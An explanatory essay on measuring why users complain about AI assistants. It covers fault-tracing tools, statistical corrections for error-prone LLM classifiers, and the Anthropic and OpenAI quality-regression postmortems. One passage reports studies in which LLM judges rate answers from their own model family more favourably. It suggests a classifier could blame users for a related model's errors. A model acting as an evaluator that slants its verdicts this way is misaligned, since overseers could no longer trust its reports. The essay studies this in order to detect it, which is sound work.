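TRACE uses one stage to detect whether the user was dissatisfied and another to diagnose why. The diagnosis stage identifies the difference between what the user expected and what the agent produced, then traces it back through the record to the earliest step that could explain it. A third stage treats this diagnosis as a hypothesis, inspects the files involved and recommends a repair for a person to approve.

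The researchers tested it on 60 synthetic records with known faults and 15 without. Detection was perfect. It was also perfect when they simply asked a language model whether the user was dissatisfied, so the invented users were probably much easier to read than the real ones in *Beyond Fluent Responses*. The second step found the exact source of the fault in 72.7% of cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 85%, and the right source was among its top three in 85%. (No whole number out of 60 gives 72.7%, so this figure may come from fewer records or from several runs.)

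The extra evidence matters in the third step because different faults can lead to the same user correction. If the agent gives an old price, its reference document may be out of date, or the new price may be missing altogether. On faults of this kind, TRACE chose the right type of repair 33% of the time without opening the files and 83% of the time after opening them.

However, all six types of fault in the test concern the material around the model, such as outdated documents and wrong tool descriptions. The test includes no plain model errors, unclear requests or unreasonable users, so it can't show whether TRACE would attribute the model's own mistake to a document. The diagnosis also relies on the agent listing the documents it used in its written reasoning, and a real agent may leave out some that influenced it.

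Even a complete log doesn't show outside events or changed expectations, so a classifier will tend to miss these just as expert reviewers do.

### When a model judges its own family

A classifier may be too lenient when it labels complaints about a related model. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models from four families answered 620 medical questions from doctors and then ranked the answers. On average, models placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. All eight did this, although they weren't told who wrote each answer. Revealing the names slightly reduced the bias, so hiding them does not remove it.

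The bias extends to other models in the same family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open-weight models, and no model judged its own answers. Judges still gave answers from their own family between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support than judges from the other families did. Familiarity may partly explain this, since text from their own family was easier for judges to predict.

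Neither study asked models to explain complaints, but a classifier with this bias could easily attribute a related model's mistake to an unclear request. To check for this, a company could have two unrelated classifiers label the same set of complaints, some about its own assistant and some about a competitor's.

| Share labelled "model error" (invented figures) | Company's classifier | Rival's classifier |
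|---|---|---|
| Complaints about the company's assistant | 20% | 28% |
| Complaints about the rival's assistant | 30% | 26% |

When only the company's classifier is used, the rival's model looks worse by 10 points. Awuni and colleagues warn against inferring bias from such a comparison, because the rival's model may in fact make more errors. It is better to keep the complaints the same and change the classifier. Each classifier finds fewer errors in its own family's answers than the other classifier does, by 8 points for the company's and 4 for the rival's. That suggests bias, but people still have to read some of the complaints to find out which labels are right.

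### Using rough labels to find cases

A classifier's labels can be useful even when many of them are wrong. Suppose 150 of April's 3,150 complaints come from the fault that drops spreadsheet rows. A classifier flags 200 complaints as upload problems, and 80 of those come from the fault. An engineer who reads 50 of the flagged complaints will find about 20 real cases, compared with two or three if she reads 50 chosen at random from the whole month. She can then upload the same files again and see whether rows go missing.

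The figure of 200 is much less useful as a count because it includes 120 false alarms and leaves out 70 real cases. The company would need to correct it using complaints that people have checked.

Samsung used AsTrix to find failures and train its assistant on similar examples. The share of tasks completed rose from 83.1% to 92.6% between June 2022 and March 2024. Mahato and colleagues credit AsTrix, but the comparison has no control group, so other changes over those 21 months could also explain the rise.

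A fixed list can also hide a new fault. If an update starts dropping rows from uploaded files and the list has no category for upload problems, the complaints may be filed under "model error", where nobody will look for a broken tool. AsTrix sent cases that matched none of its categories to language experts. That is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't catch a new fault that fits an old category.

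## Correcting reason counts for classifier errors

Suppose a classifier labels 945 of April's 3,150 complaints, or 30%, as model errors. The company has tested this classifier on 300 old complaints that experts had diagnosed. It recognised 80 of the 100 model errors, so its sensitivity is 0.80. It correctly ruled out a model error in 170 of the other 200 complaints, so its specificity is 0.85.

With these error rates, the raw share of 30% is too high. The classifier misses a fifth of the model errors, but it also mislabels 15% of the much larger group of other complaints as model errors. Even a very accurate classifier can overcount a rare cause, as a single reviewer can.

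### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for medical screening tests. Let $\theta$ be the true share of model errors and $p$ the share the classifier reports. With sensitivity $Se$ and specificity $Sp$,

$$p = Se\,\theta + (1 - Sp)(1-\theta)$$

The first term is the model errors that the classifier catches, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

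$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1} = \frac{0.30 + 0.85 - 1}{0.80 + 0.85 - 1} = \frac{0.15}{0.65} \approx 23.1\%$$

The corrected count is about 727 complaints instead of 945. The classifier found roughly 582 of the 727, missed 145 and added 363 false alarms. The denominator, Youden's $J$, is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the truth.

The raw share is right only when the misses and false alarms cancel, which for this classifier would require a true share of 43%. They nearly cancelled in *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents. The study's classifier flagged 26.1% of the add-ons, and the correction moved this only to 26.5%, although the classifier had missed 11 of the 63 flawed add-ons in a test set. Its results would need a larger correction in a collection where far fewer add-ons were flawed.

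### Intervals that include calibration error

The 300 old complaints are a calibration set, meaning cases with both an expert's verdict and a classifier's label. They give only estimates of the sensitivity and specificity, so the interval has to allow for error in both. The approximate variance is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\text{Var}(p) + \hat\theta^2\,\text{Var}(Se) + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\text{Var}(Sp)}{J^2}$$

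If the company treated 0.80 and 0.85 as exact, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 21% to 26%. With calibration error included, the interval runs from 16% to 30%. Classifying ten times as many complaints would barely narrow it, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 300 expert verdicts.

Researchers often use a bootstrap instead, which repeats the whole calculation on randomly resampled data. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, which measured how often human and AI reviewers of scientific papers raise the same criticism. GPT-5.4 compared 65,704 pairs of criticisms. In a calibration set of 164 pairs, it recognised 61 of the 70 matching pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94. After correction, 5.1% of pairs between a human and an AI reviewer matched, with an interval of 0.3% to 9.0%. Such a small overlap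 is hard to measure because the false alarm rate is based on just three mistakes and could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%.

### Several reasons at once

If each complaint gets exactly one label, the company can correct the counts for all the reasons together. To do this, it needs a confusion matrix, which shows how often the classifier assigns each label to complaints with each true reason.

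| Classifier's label (invented figures) | True model error | True software fault | True other cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | 80% | 30% | 10% |
| Software fault | 5% | 60% | 5% |
| Other | 15% | 10% | 85% |

Call this matrix $M$. If $\boldsymbol\theta$ lists the true shares and $\mathbf{p}$ the reported ones, then

$$\mathbf{p} = M\boldsymbol\theta, \qquad \hat{\boldsymbol\theta} = M^{-1}\mathbf{p}$$

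Suppose the classifier reports 30% model errors, 21.5% software faults and 48.5% other causes. Solving the three equations gives corrected shares of 20%, 30% and 50%, respectively. Software faults are more common than model errors, but the classifier mistakes nearly a third of them for model errors.

The matrix also shows why specificity can change even if the classifier doesn't. Here, the classifier wrongly labels 17.5% of the complaints without a model error as model errors. If software faults fell to 10% of complaints and other causes rose to 70%, that figure would fall to 12.5%, because other causes are easier to tell apart from model errors than software faults are. A specificity measured in March may therefore be wrong for April if the mix of complaints without a model error has changed.

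If a complaint can have several labels, the company can apply the Rogan-Gladen formula to each label separately. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026) does this for Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency. The correction lowered the share of promotional posts from 23.9% to 15.0% and the share of educational posts from 23.3% to 19.5%, while most other labels barely changed. But the corrected educational share was 12.7% with one annotator's labels as the reference and 24.0% with the other's. The correction can only estimate how the experts would have labelled the posts, so it can't settle a disagreement between them.

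### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, doesn't need the sensitivity or specificity. Let $y_i$ be 1 if an expert would find a model error in complaint $i$, and $f_i$ be 1 if the classifier does. For any set of complaints,

$$\text{average of } y = \text{average of } f + \text{average of } (y - f)$$

The company knows the average of $f$ because the classifier has labelled everything. It can estimate the average of $y - f$ by having experts label a random sample. Suppose the experts label 300 of April's complaints and find model errors in 72 (24%), while the classifier finds model errors in 93 of the same 300 (31%). The classifier is 7 points too high on the sample, so the company subtracts 7 points from the classifier's 30% for the whole month and gets 23%.

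This correction works whatever kinds of mistakes the classifier makes. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) calls this the method's central strength, because nobody has to describe a complicated model's errors correctly. But the labelled complaints must be a random sample of the ones being counted, or the company must weight them as it would in any stratified review, so the set of 100 old model errors and 200 other complaints would not be suitable.

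When there are several reasons to count, PPI makes the same subtraction for each one. *From Narratives to Numbers* (2024) develops a version of PPI for several categories and uses it to estimate causes of death from written accounts.

Plain PPI trusts the classifier fully and then subtracts its average error, which adds noise if the classifier is poor. *PPI++* (2023) introduces a weight $\lambda$:

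$$\hat\theta = \bar y_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\left(\bar f_{\text{all}} - \bar f_{\text{sample}}\right)$$

With $\lambda = 0$ the company ignores the classifier, and with $\lambda = 1$ it gets plain PPI. The best $\lambda$ here is the covariance of $y$ and $f$ divided by the variance of $f$. PULSE, the method behind the star-rating experiments on the coding agent, uses a weight the same way.

If the company calculates sensitivity and specificity from this sample, the Rogan-Gladen estimator has the same form, with $\lambda = 1/J$. So every estimate is the experts' 24% adjusted by a multiple of the one-point gap between the whole month and the sample. Suppose the classifier caught 58 of the 72 model errors and raised 35 false alarms.

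| Method (invented figures) | $\lambda$ | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' labels only | 0 | 24.0% | 19.4% to 28.6% |
| PPI++ | 0.56 | 23.4% | 19.8% to 27.1% |
| PPI | 1 | 23.0% | 18.7% to 27.3% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.53 | 22.5% | 16.4% to 28.6% |

The one-point gap is mostly due to chance, and the Rogan-Gladen correction magnifies it. The corrected estimate has a wider interval than an estimate from the expert labels alone. With 300 expert labels, PPI++ is about as precise as an estimate from 470 expert labels without the classifier.

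That saving depends on choosing $\lambda$ well. *No Free Lunch* (2025) points out that PPI++ uses the same expert labels to estimate both the share and $\lambda$, so a small sample can produce a poor $\lambda$ and reduce or eliminate the saving.

### How the methods compare in tests

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that Rogan-Gladen is never more precise than PPI in large samples if the labelled cases are a random subset, and that well-tuned PPI++ is as precise as any standard method can be for yes-or-no labels. Each of the paper's simulations used 2,000 cases, with sensitivity and specificity between 0.6 and 0.8 and expert labels for 1%, 5% or 10% of the cases.

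They repeated each simulation 1,000 times and counted how often a nominal 90% interval contained the true value. In most simulations, the raw share's interval contained it far less than 90% of the time. The corrected methods' intervals contained it about 90% of the time, or more often for Rogan-Gladen with few labels. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than plain PPI intervals. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

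The classifiers looked worse in a test on real votes from Chatbot Arena. The researchers used between 414 and 494 votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with each of three rivals. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predicted which answer people had preferred, and the methods used the human votes for only a tenth of the cases. The table gives the results for 90% intervals.

| Method | Average width of interval, in points | How often it contained the truth |
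|---|---|---|
| Raw share | – | From 0% to nearly 100% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 76 to 96 | 100% |
| PPI | 35 to 44 | Slightly above 90% |
| PPI++ | 27 to 30 | About 90% |

PPI++ was clearly the best of these, but the comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, which is to use only the 41 to 49 human votes. An ordinary 90% interval from those votes would be about 23 to 26 points wide, so the predictions seem to have added nothing, probably because they were so weak, with $J$ between 0.14 and 0.46. A company should always calculate this labels-only estimate as well, to check that its classifier improves on it.

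### False differences between versions

Comparing two versions of an assistant is riskier than estimating the share of complaints caused by model errors for one version. Suppose that share is 20% for both versions, and the classifier's sensitivity is 0.80 for both. Its specificity is 0.85 for version A but only 0.75 for version B, perhaps because version B writes in a hesitant style that the classifier wrongly labels as error.

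| Invented figures | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| True share of model errors | 20% | 20% |
| Model errors caught | 16% | 16% |
| False alarms | 12% | 20% |
| Reported share | 28% | 36% |
| Corrected with version A's error rates | 20% | 32% |
| Corrected with each version's own error rates | 20% | 20% |

The raw figures show a false increase of 8 points. If the company calibrates the classifier on version A and uses those error rates for both versions, the false increase grows to 12 points. The figures in the table have no sampling error, so collecting more complaints wouldn't help.

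Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a formula for this bias. If version B's sensitivity differs from A's by $\Delta Se$ and its specificity by $\Delta Sp$, then using A's rates for B adds

$$\frac{\theta_B\,\Delta Se - (1-\theta_B)\,\Delta Sp}{J_A} = \frac{0.2 \times 0 - 0.8 \times (-0.10)}{0.65} \approx 12 \text{ points}$$

Dividing by $J$ makes the bias worse for weak classifiers. In one of Fiedler's simulations, $J$ was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other. Correcting both with the same error rates gave a more biased comparison than making no correction.

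Fiedler also tested the methods on two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which answered questions from the exam-style benchmark MMLU-Pro. Two other models judged whether the small models' reasoning led to the right answer, without seeing the final choice. The benchmark has an answer key, so the true difference in accuracy was known. These are the results with Mistral Large as the judge.

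| Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points (95% interval) | Biology | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw labels | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) |

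In biology, the shared correction favoured the wrong model with high confidence. Even PPI++ overstated the lead, and its interval narrowly excluded the true value. Fiedler links this to the judge's poor quality, since $J$ was only 0.09 for Gemma. Chance may also have contributed, because all the PPI++ results rely on a single random split of the questions into labelled and unlabelled sets, and an unlucky split would affect every result in the same direction.

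Fiedler recommends calculating $J$ for each model and checking whether the difference between models could be zero. In biology, the difference was −0.29, with an interval far from zero, so the check correctly flagged a problem. In maths, the interval included zero, but the shared correction still produced a false lead for Qwen.

The check would often fail for complaints too. With 300 expert labels for each version, a test of the difference in $J$ would miss the fault in the invented example about three times in four. Comparing the two specificities would detect it about four times in five, so the company should test sensitivity and specificity separately. $J$ can also be the same for both versions if one rate rises as much as the other falls, although the formula shows that the comparison would still be biased.

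Using the same error rates for both versions is safe only if the chance of a mistake depends solely on the true reason for the complaint. Evidence from AI agents suggests this often isn't so. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) calibrated judges on one agent's work and applied the correction to another's. The correction raised the average error in comparisons between agents from 4.3 to 6.7 points and did more harm than good in 58% of the 180 cases. Landesberg and Narayan point out that error rates can change even when both versions get identical requests, because a judge may react to the style or length of a new version's responses.

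PPI and PPI++ avoid this problem by requiring a fresh random sample for each version. Fiedler shows that a company can't skip the new sample by reusing version A's labels in the PPI++ formula, because the only weight that then gives the right answer is $1/J$, which turns the method back into Rogan-Gladen.

Calibrating each condition separately can leave the estimated difference too imprecise to support a conclusion. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected two conditions of an experiment separately and got an interval of −15 to +20 points for the difference between them. It adds that more labels would have narrowed the interval but would not have fixed another weakness, that the labelled cases came from a different set than the cases being compared.

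### Rare reasons

When a reason is rare, its corrected count depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate. April's 3,150 complaints included 30 about deleted files and other severe problems. A classifier with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.97 would flag about 120 complaints as severe, of which only 27 would be severe. If experts had found nine false alarms among 300 ordinary complaints, the true false alarm rate could be anywhere from about 1.4% to 5.6%. The corrected number of severe complaints could then be anything from zero to nearly 90, and the formula gives a negative number at the highest false alarm rates in that range.

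*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest handles labeling errors when it estimates how often users see posts that break its rules. A language model labels a random sample of content every day. If 0.1% of views involve a violating post, a false alarm rate of 0.1% nearly doubles the measured figure, whereas missing a tenth of the real violations lowers it by only a tenth. Pinterest therefore writes its prompts mainly to avoid false alarms, and it spends most of its checking budget on harmless posts, because only these show how often false alarms occur.

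Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure. It applies the Rogan-Gladen correction when the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the labelling bias approaches the smallest change it wants to detect. Leaving the figure uncorrected is sensible when the false alarm rate is very low, because correcting for a tiny, poorly measured error can add more noise than the bias it removes. When the measured rate jumps, Pinterest relabels the same posts and sends the most influential ones to experts before accepting that the jump is real.

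Another remedy is to narrow the data to a subset where the rare reason is more common. In the Texas crash study, Rafe and Das corrected the count only among reports that their word search had flagged, where pregnancies were common. Across all five million reports, pregnancies were so rare that a specificity even slightly below 1 would have produced more false alarms than real cases. A company could likewise search its feedback for phrases such as "deleted" or "lost my file" and have experts read every match.

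### Weak and silent classifiers

A classifier with sensitivity 0.55 and specificity 0.50 is barely better than a coin toss. Its $J$ is 0.05, so a chance change of one point in the reported share moves the Rogan-Gladen estimate by 20 points. PPI++ works better here because $\lambda$ falls towards zero and the estimate approaches the one from the experts' labels alone. The company can use that estimate, but it has gained nothing from running the classifier.

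A classifier that flags nothing leaves Rogan-Gladen with nothing to correct. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. In 100 test conversations, the automatic check that decides whether a conversation has failed reported no failures, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. With $p = 0$, the formula gives

$$\hat\theta = \frac{Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1} \le 0$$

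for any classifier better than chance. A reported rate of zero is compatible with no defects or with a great many that the check can't detect. PPI would still work here, because the classifier's average is zero and the correction is simply the experts' own figure.

The language model inside the system detected many of the problems and wrote notes about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 concerned the shopping cart or the step where the customer confirms the order, and the model scored 113 of them as problems of "brand voice". None of its three categories, intent, brand voice and personalisation, was suitable for these bugs. The final check did not use the scores anyway and reported only crashes and a few fixed tests. Better categories would help far more here than a statistical correction.

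Zhang and colleagues also calculate that if such a check reported a 10% failure rate, the true rate might be between 29% and 56%. This range is only an illustration because they assumed the specificity, and their sensitivity of about 0.2 is the share of recurring problems caught, not the share of individual failures. The test conversations also came from a program that put extra emphasis on the kinds of order that the check handles badly.

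### How many labels to buy and when to renew them

The number of expert labels depends on the margin of error the company can accept. For PPI++ with a large number of classified complaints, it is roughly

$$m = \frac{1.96^2\,\theta(1-\theta)(1-c^2)}{h^2}$$

where $h$ is the margin and $c$ is the correlation between the classifier's labels and the experts'. The factor $1 - c^2$ is the same one that CUPED achieves with earlier behaviour. In the sample of 300, $c$ is about 0.6.

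| Margin of error, for a share near 24% (invented figures) | Experts only | With PPI++ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 280 | 180 |
| 3 points | 780 | 500 |
| 2 points | 1,750 | 1,120 |

To estimate the difference between two versions with a margin of 3 points, the company needs about 1,000 labels for each version.

Zhang and colleagues suggest about 200 labelled examples for a calibrated estimate in their own setting. That is a reasonable start for a common reason, but if a quarter of the examples are model errors, the sensitivity estimate is based on only 50 cases and has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. For a reason behind 1% of complaints, a random sample of 200 would include about two real cases.

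If the company replaces the classifier, it can run the new one on complaints that experts have already labelled, without collecting new verdicts. It should do this even when a supplier updates the model behind the classifier, because models differ in how many violations they catch. Dobi and colleagues compared several leading models with a single human reviewer, and the share of violations each model caught ranged from 14 percentage points below the reviewer's to 8 points above. If the company changes the definition of a reason, experts have to relabel at least the cases near the new boundary.

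When a new version of the assistant is released, PPI++ requires a new random sample, and Rogan-Gladen requires a check that the old error rates still apply. The same is true after a large change in the kinds of complaint, such as one caused by an influx of users who write in another language. Because the company won't always notice such a change, it is better to label ten random complaints a day than 300 once a month. The monthly total is about the same, but after a sudden change the company will already have some labels from before and after it.

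## How investigations at Anthropic and OpenAI traced waves of complaints

Between August 2025 and April 2026, users complained in three large waves that an assistant had got worse. Two were about Anthropic's Claude and one was about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Both companies investigated and published their findings, which don't mention a frozen reference model. Their engineers mostly started from the complaints and worked back to the causes.

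### Anthropic, August and September 2025

Users began reporting worse answers in early August 2025. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company couldn't at first distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the reports had persisted and become more frequent.

There were reasons to doubt the reports. Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. OpenAI had just released GPT-5, which Willison (2025) considered truly competitive with Claude for writing code, so some users may have raised their standards, as Chatbot Arena's voters did when rating models that had not changed.

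But Anthropic found three faults, all in the software and servers that run the models.

| Fault | Start | What went wrong | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Servers set up for very long inputs answered some ordinary requests | Sonnet 4 |
| Output corruption | 25 August | Unlikely tokens got a high probability, so an English answer might contain Thai | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
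| Token selection bug | 25 or 26 August | A fast way of finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned the wrong ones | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |

The routing error initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, a share small enough to be hard to notice in overall complaint rates. If users complained in 2% of conversations on the right servers and 10% on the wrong ones, the overall rate would rise from 2.00% to 2.06%. Anthropic would need about 760,000 conversations from before the fault and another 760,000 from after it to detect that change reliably. If its log recorded which type of server had answered, about 135 conversations on each type would be enough.

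On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the routing error much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Negative reports spiked on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to such a routine change. A dated list of every change would have helped, although the releases of 25 and 26 August would also have been possible causes.

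About 30% of the Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server, though they may not all have noticed a problem. If each message independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 44 messages would have a 30% chance of at least one misrouted message. But the routing was "sticky", so a user whose first message went to the wrong server would probably stay there. One developer could therefore have problems all afternoon while a colleague saw nothing wrong.

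Anthropic's usual evaluations missed these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still finishes the task. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially if the user hadn't submitted them as feedback.

The output corruption had the most distinctive symptom, since rising expectations can't explain a Thai greeting in an English answer. The token selection bug was much harder to diagnose. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug's behaviour changed when engineers switched on their debugging tools. They eventually isolated it in a short program that gave correct results on ordinary processors but not on TPUs, Google's AI chips. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until Anthropic removed the workaround, believing the underlying problem was solved. The company doesn't explain what led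 it to the routing error.

Anthropic expanded its public explanation over time. In late August, it acknowledged 56.5 hours of degraded answers from Opus 4.1. By 17 September, its list of affected models had grown to five. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, shows that the company added Opus 3 on 12 September, ten minutes before announcing that it had found the root causes. Engineers never reproduced the token selection bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the related change there as a precaution.

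Anthropic published no complaint counts, so nobody outside the company can estimate how many complaints the faults caused. It also doesn't mention using customers who accessed the same models through other companies' cloud services as a comparison group. The routing error affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% on Google's, and the output corruption affected neither service. If complaints had risen just as much among those customers, the faults couldn't have been the main reason for the rise.

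### OpenAI's Codex, October 2025

Complaints about Codex increased around 15 September 2025, when OpenAI launched a new model for it, GPT-5-Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025) reports that the team investigated even though neither their own use of Codex nor its main metrics showed a problem.

The OpenAI team first improved the command for sending feedback, so that they could trace a report to the exact conversation and the hardware that had processed it. They moved all employees to the same setup as customers. They removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn a piece of software on or off for some users, so that there were fewer combinations to check. They were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day, while a separate group spent the week proposing causes and testing them one by one.

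Tracing reports to hardware is useful only if the company also knows what share of sessions each type of hardware handles. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports come from older machines. If those machines handle 10% of sessions, their sessions lead to reports at the same rate as the rest. If they handle 5%, the rate is about 2.1 times as high. Even then, the difference could come from the users, perhaps because older machines serve a region where people bring harder tasks.

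OpenAI trained models on hardware, software version, time of day and other features to predict whether users would keep using Codex. It also ran the same tests on every type of hardware, so that differences between users couldn't affect the result. Some older hardware did slightly worse on the tests, and the retention models gave this finding some support. OpenAI removed those machines, but it doesn't report how large the difference was in either the tests or retention.

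| Suspected cause | What the team found |
|---|---|
| Older hardware | Slightly worse results |
| Compaction | Quality falls as compactions add up in a session |
| Sampling bug | Some answers switched language, in under 0.25% of sessions |
| Failed file edits | The model sometimes deleted and recreated a file when an edit failed |
| Slow tasks | The model sometimes retried a task with longer and longer time limits |
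| New versions of the program, since 0.40 | No loss of quality |
| Web search and two months of prompt changes | No contribution to a decline |
| Format of requests | Two extra line breaks, with no effect on performance |

Codex compacts a conversation when it nearly reaches the limit on how much text the model can take in. It asks the model for a summary, clears the conversation and continues from the summary. A growing share of sessions used compaction, and repeated compaction meant summarising earlier summaries. Typical session length had hardly changed, so the growth seems more likely to have come from the feature itself than from longer tasks. OpenAI improved the summaries and added a warning to users to start new conversations when possible.

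The team also found that users were connecting more outside tools to Codex, and it recommended simpler setups. Complaints involving these tools are hard to assign to either system or context. The tools are part of the system that produces the answers, but users chose to install them, and Codex might have handled them better.

OpenAI's team found no large fault that could explain a steady decline. It attributed the complaints to a mix of small faults and changes in how people used Codex. That explanation is plausible, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing such an unsatisfying answer. But the team could rule out only the kinds of fault its tests could detect.

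### The regression that remained until January 2026

They did miss one fault. John Zachary Fitch, an outside developer, describes in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* how he traced a severe slowdown to a security measure that OpenAI had merged into the code on 30 September 2025. He says the measure first reached users on 1 October, in version 0.43.0.

The measure ran before the main program started and deleted certain environment variables, which tell software where to find the libraries it needs. When Codex then launched a program on the user's computer, that program might not find its fast mathematical library or the software for the graphics processor, and would use something slower without reporting an error. One of Fitch's test calculations took 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.239 seconds without it, a factor of 11. He also reports slowdowns of 100 to 300 times for work on graphics processors,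 but doesn't give the underlying timings.

Fitch reported the cause, with a way to reproduce it, on 8 January 2026. OpenAI merged a fix the next day. In its release notes for version 0.80.0, OpenAI confirms slowdowns of at least tenfold and thanks him for the investigation. In the note attached to the fix, OpenAI confirms where the measure came from and explains that the company had added it as a precaution, not because of a known security problem. The note also cites a lower-numbered issue, so someone had probably reported a related problem earlier. Fitch's account is the only source for the release date of 1 October.

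His criticism of OpenAI goes too far. He writes that its team investigated for weeks and walked away without finding the root cause, but the team describes about a week of intensive work, on a different question. Complaints had increased two weeks before the faulty version came out, and the fault affected only computers with particular setups. It can't have been the main cause of the wave. (His page also has a section labelled as relevant to recruiters.)

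Still, OpenAI had tested every version since 0.40, including the one Fitch blames. Those tests could have exposed the fault only if they ran the affected kind of software on a computer that needed the missing variables. Users had also complained that tasks took too long, and OpenAI replied that its measurements showed delays getting shorter. But its detailed analysis covered its own back-end systems, and this slowdown happened on the user's machine. A scientist whose calculation took eleven times as long would have had a valid complaint that those measurements couldn't confirm.

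### Anthropic, March and April 2026

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become forgetful, slow and superficial. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces the reports to three changes in the software around the model:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default effort setting from high to medium, so that Claude spent less time reasoning before it answered. It restored the old default on 7 April.
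- On 26 March, it released a change that should have cleared old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, until a fix on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added length limits to the system prompt, Claude Code's hidden instructions. It removed the limits on 20 April.

The company began investigating in early March but again found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation. At first, neither its evaluations nor its employees' use reproduced the problems.

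The total complaint rate is hard to interpret because the changes started and ended on different dates and affected different sessions. The table uses the real dates with invented complaint rates. It assumes that users leave a tenth of sessions idle for over an hour, that the reasoning bug adds 4 percentage points to the complaint rate in those sessions, and that the other two changes each add 0.3 points in all sessions.

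| Period | Active change | Idle sessions | Other sessions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 4 March | None | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 4–25 March | Lower effort | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 26 March–6 April | Lower effort, reasoning bug | 6.3% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| 7–9 April | Reasoning bug | 6.0% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| 10–15 April | None | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 16–19 April | Length limits | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

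When the total falls on 7 April, complaints in idle sessions are still three times their normal level. A manager who saw only the total could easily conclude that the effort setting had been the whole problem. Separating idle sessions from the others exposes the bug immediately, but there are dozens of ways to divide the data. A user's report that Claude forgot everything over lunch gives somebody a reason to try this one.

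Two unrelated changes also kept staff from seeing the bug. One was an internal experiment on how messages queue. The other changed how Claude Code displayed its reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Employees were therefore using Claude Code under different conditions from many customers. Anthropic has promised that more employees will use the exact public version, which is sensible but might not have been enough here.

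Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause. The bug explained the forgetfulness, the repetition and the odd choices of tools. Anthropic believes it also explains why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast, because each request after the bug took effect failed to use a stored copy of the earlier conversation. A single fault that accounts for two kinds of complaint is good evidence of the cause, provided the same users had both.

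Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 didn't. Anthropic already knew which changes to check when it ran this test, and the result doesn't show how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

Anthropic chose the new default effort setting knowing from its tests that it slightly lowered intelligence but made waits much shorter. A message in the product explained the change. Most users kept the new default even after the company made the setting easier to find, but that doesn't mean they preferred it, since many people never change a setting.

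### Removing prompt lines one at a time

The length limits in the prompt were 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic ran an ablation with a wider set of tests, removing one line from the prompt, repeating the tests and comparing the scores. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with the limits in place for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed them.

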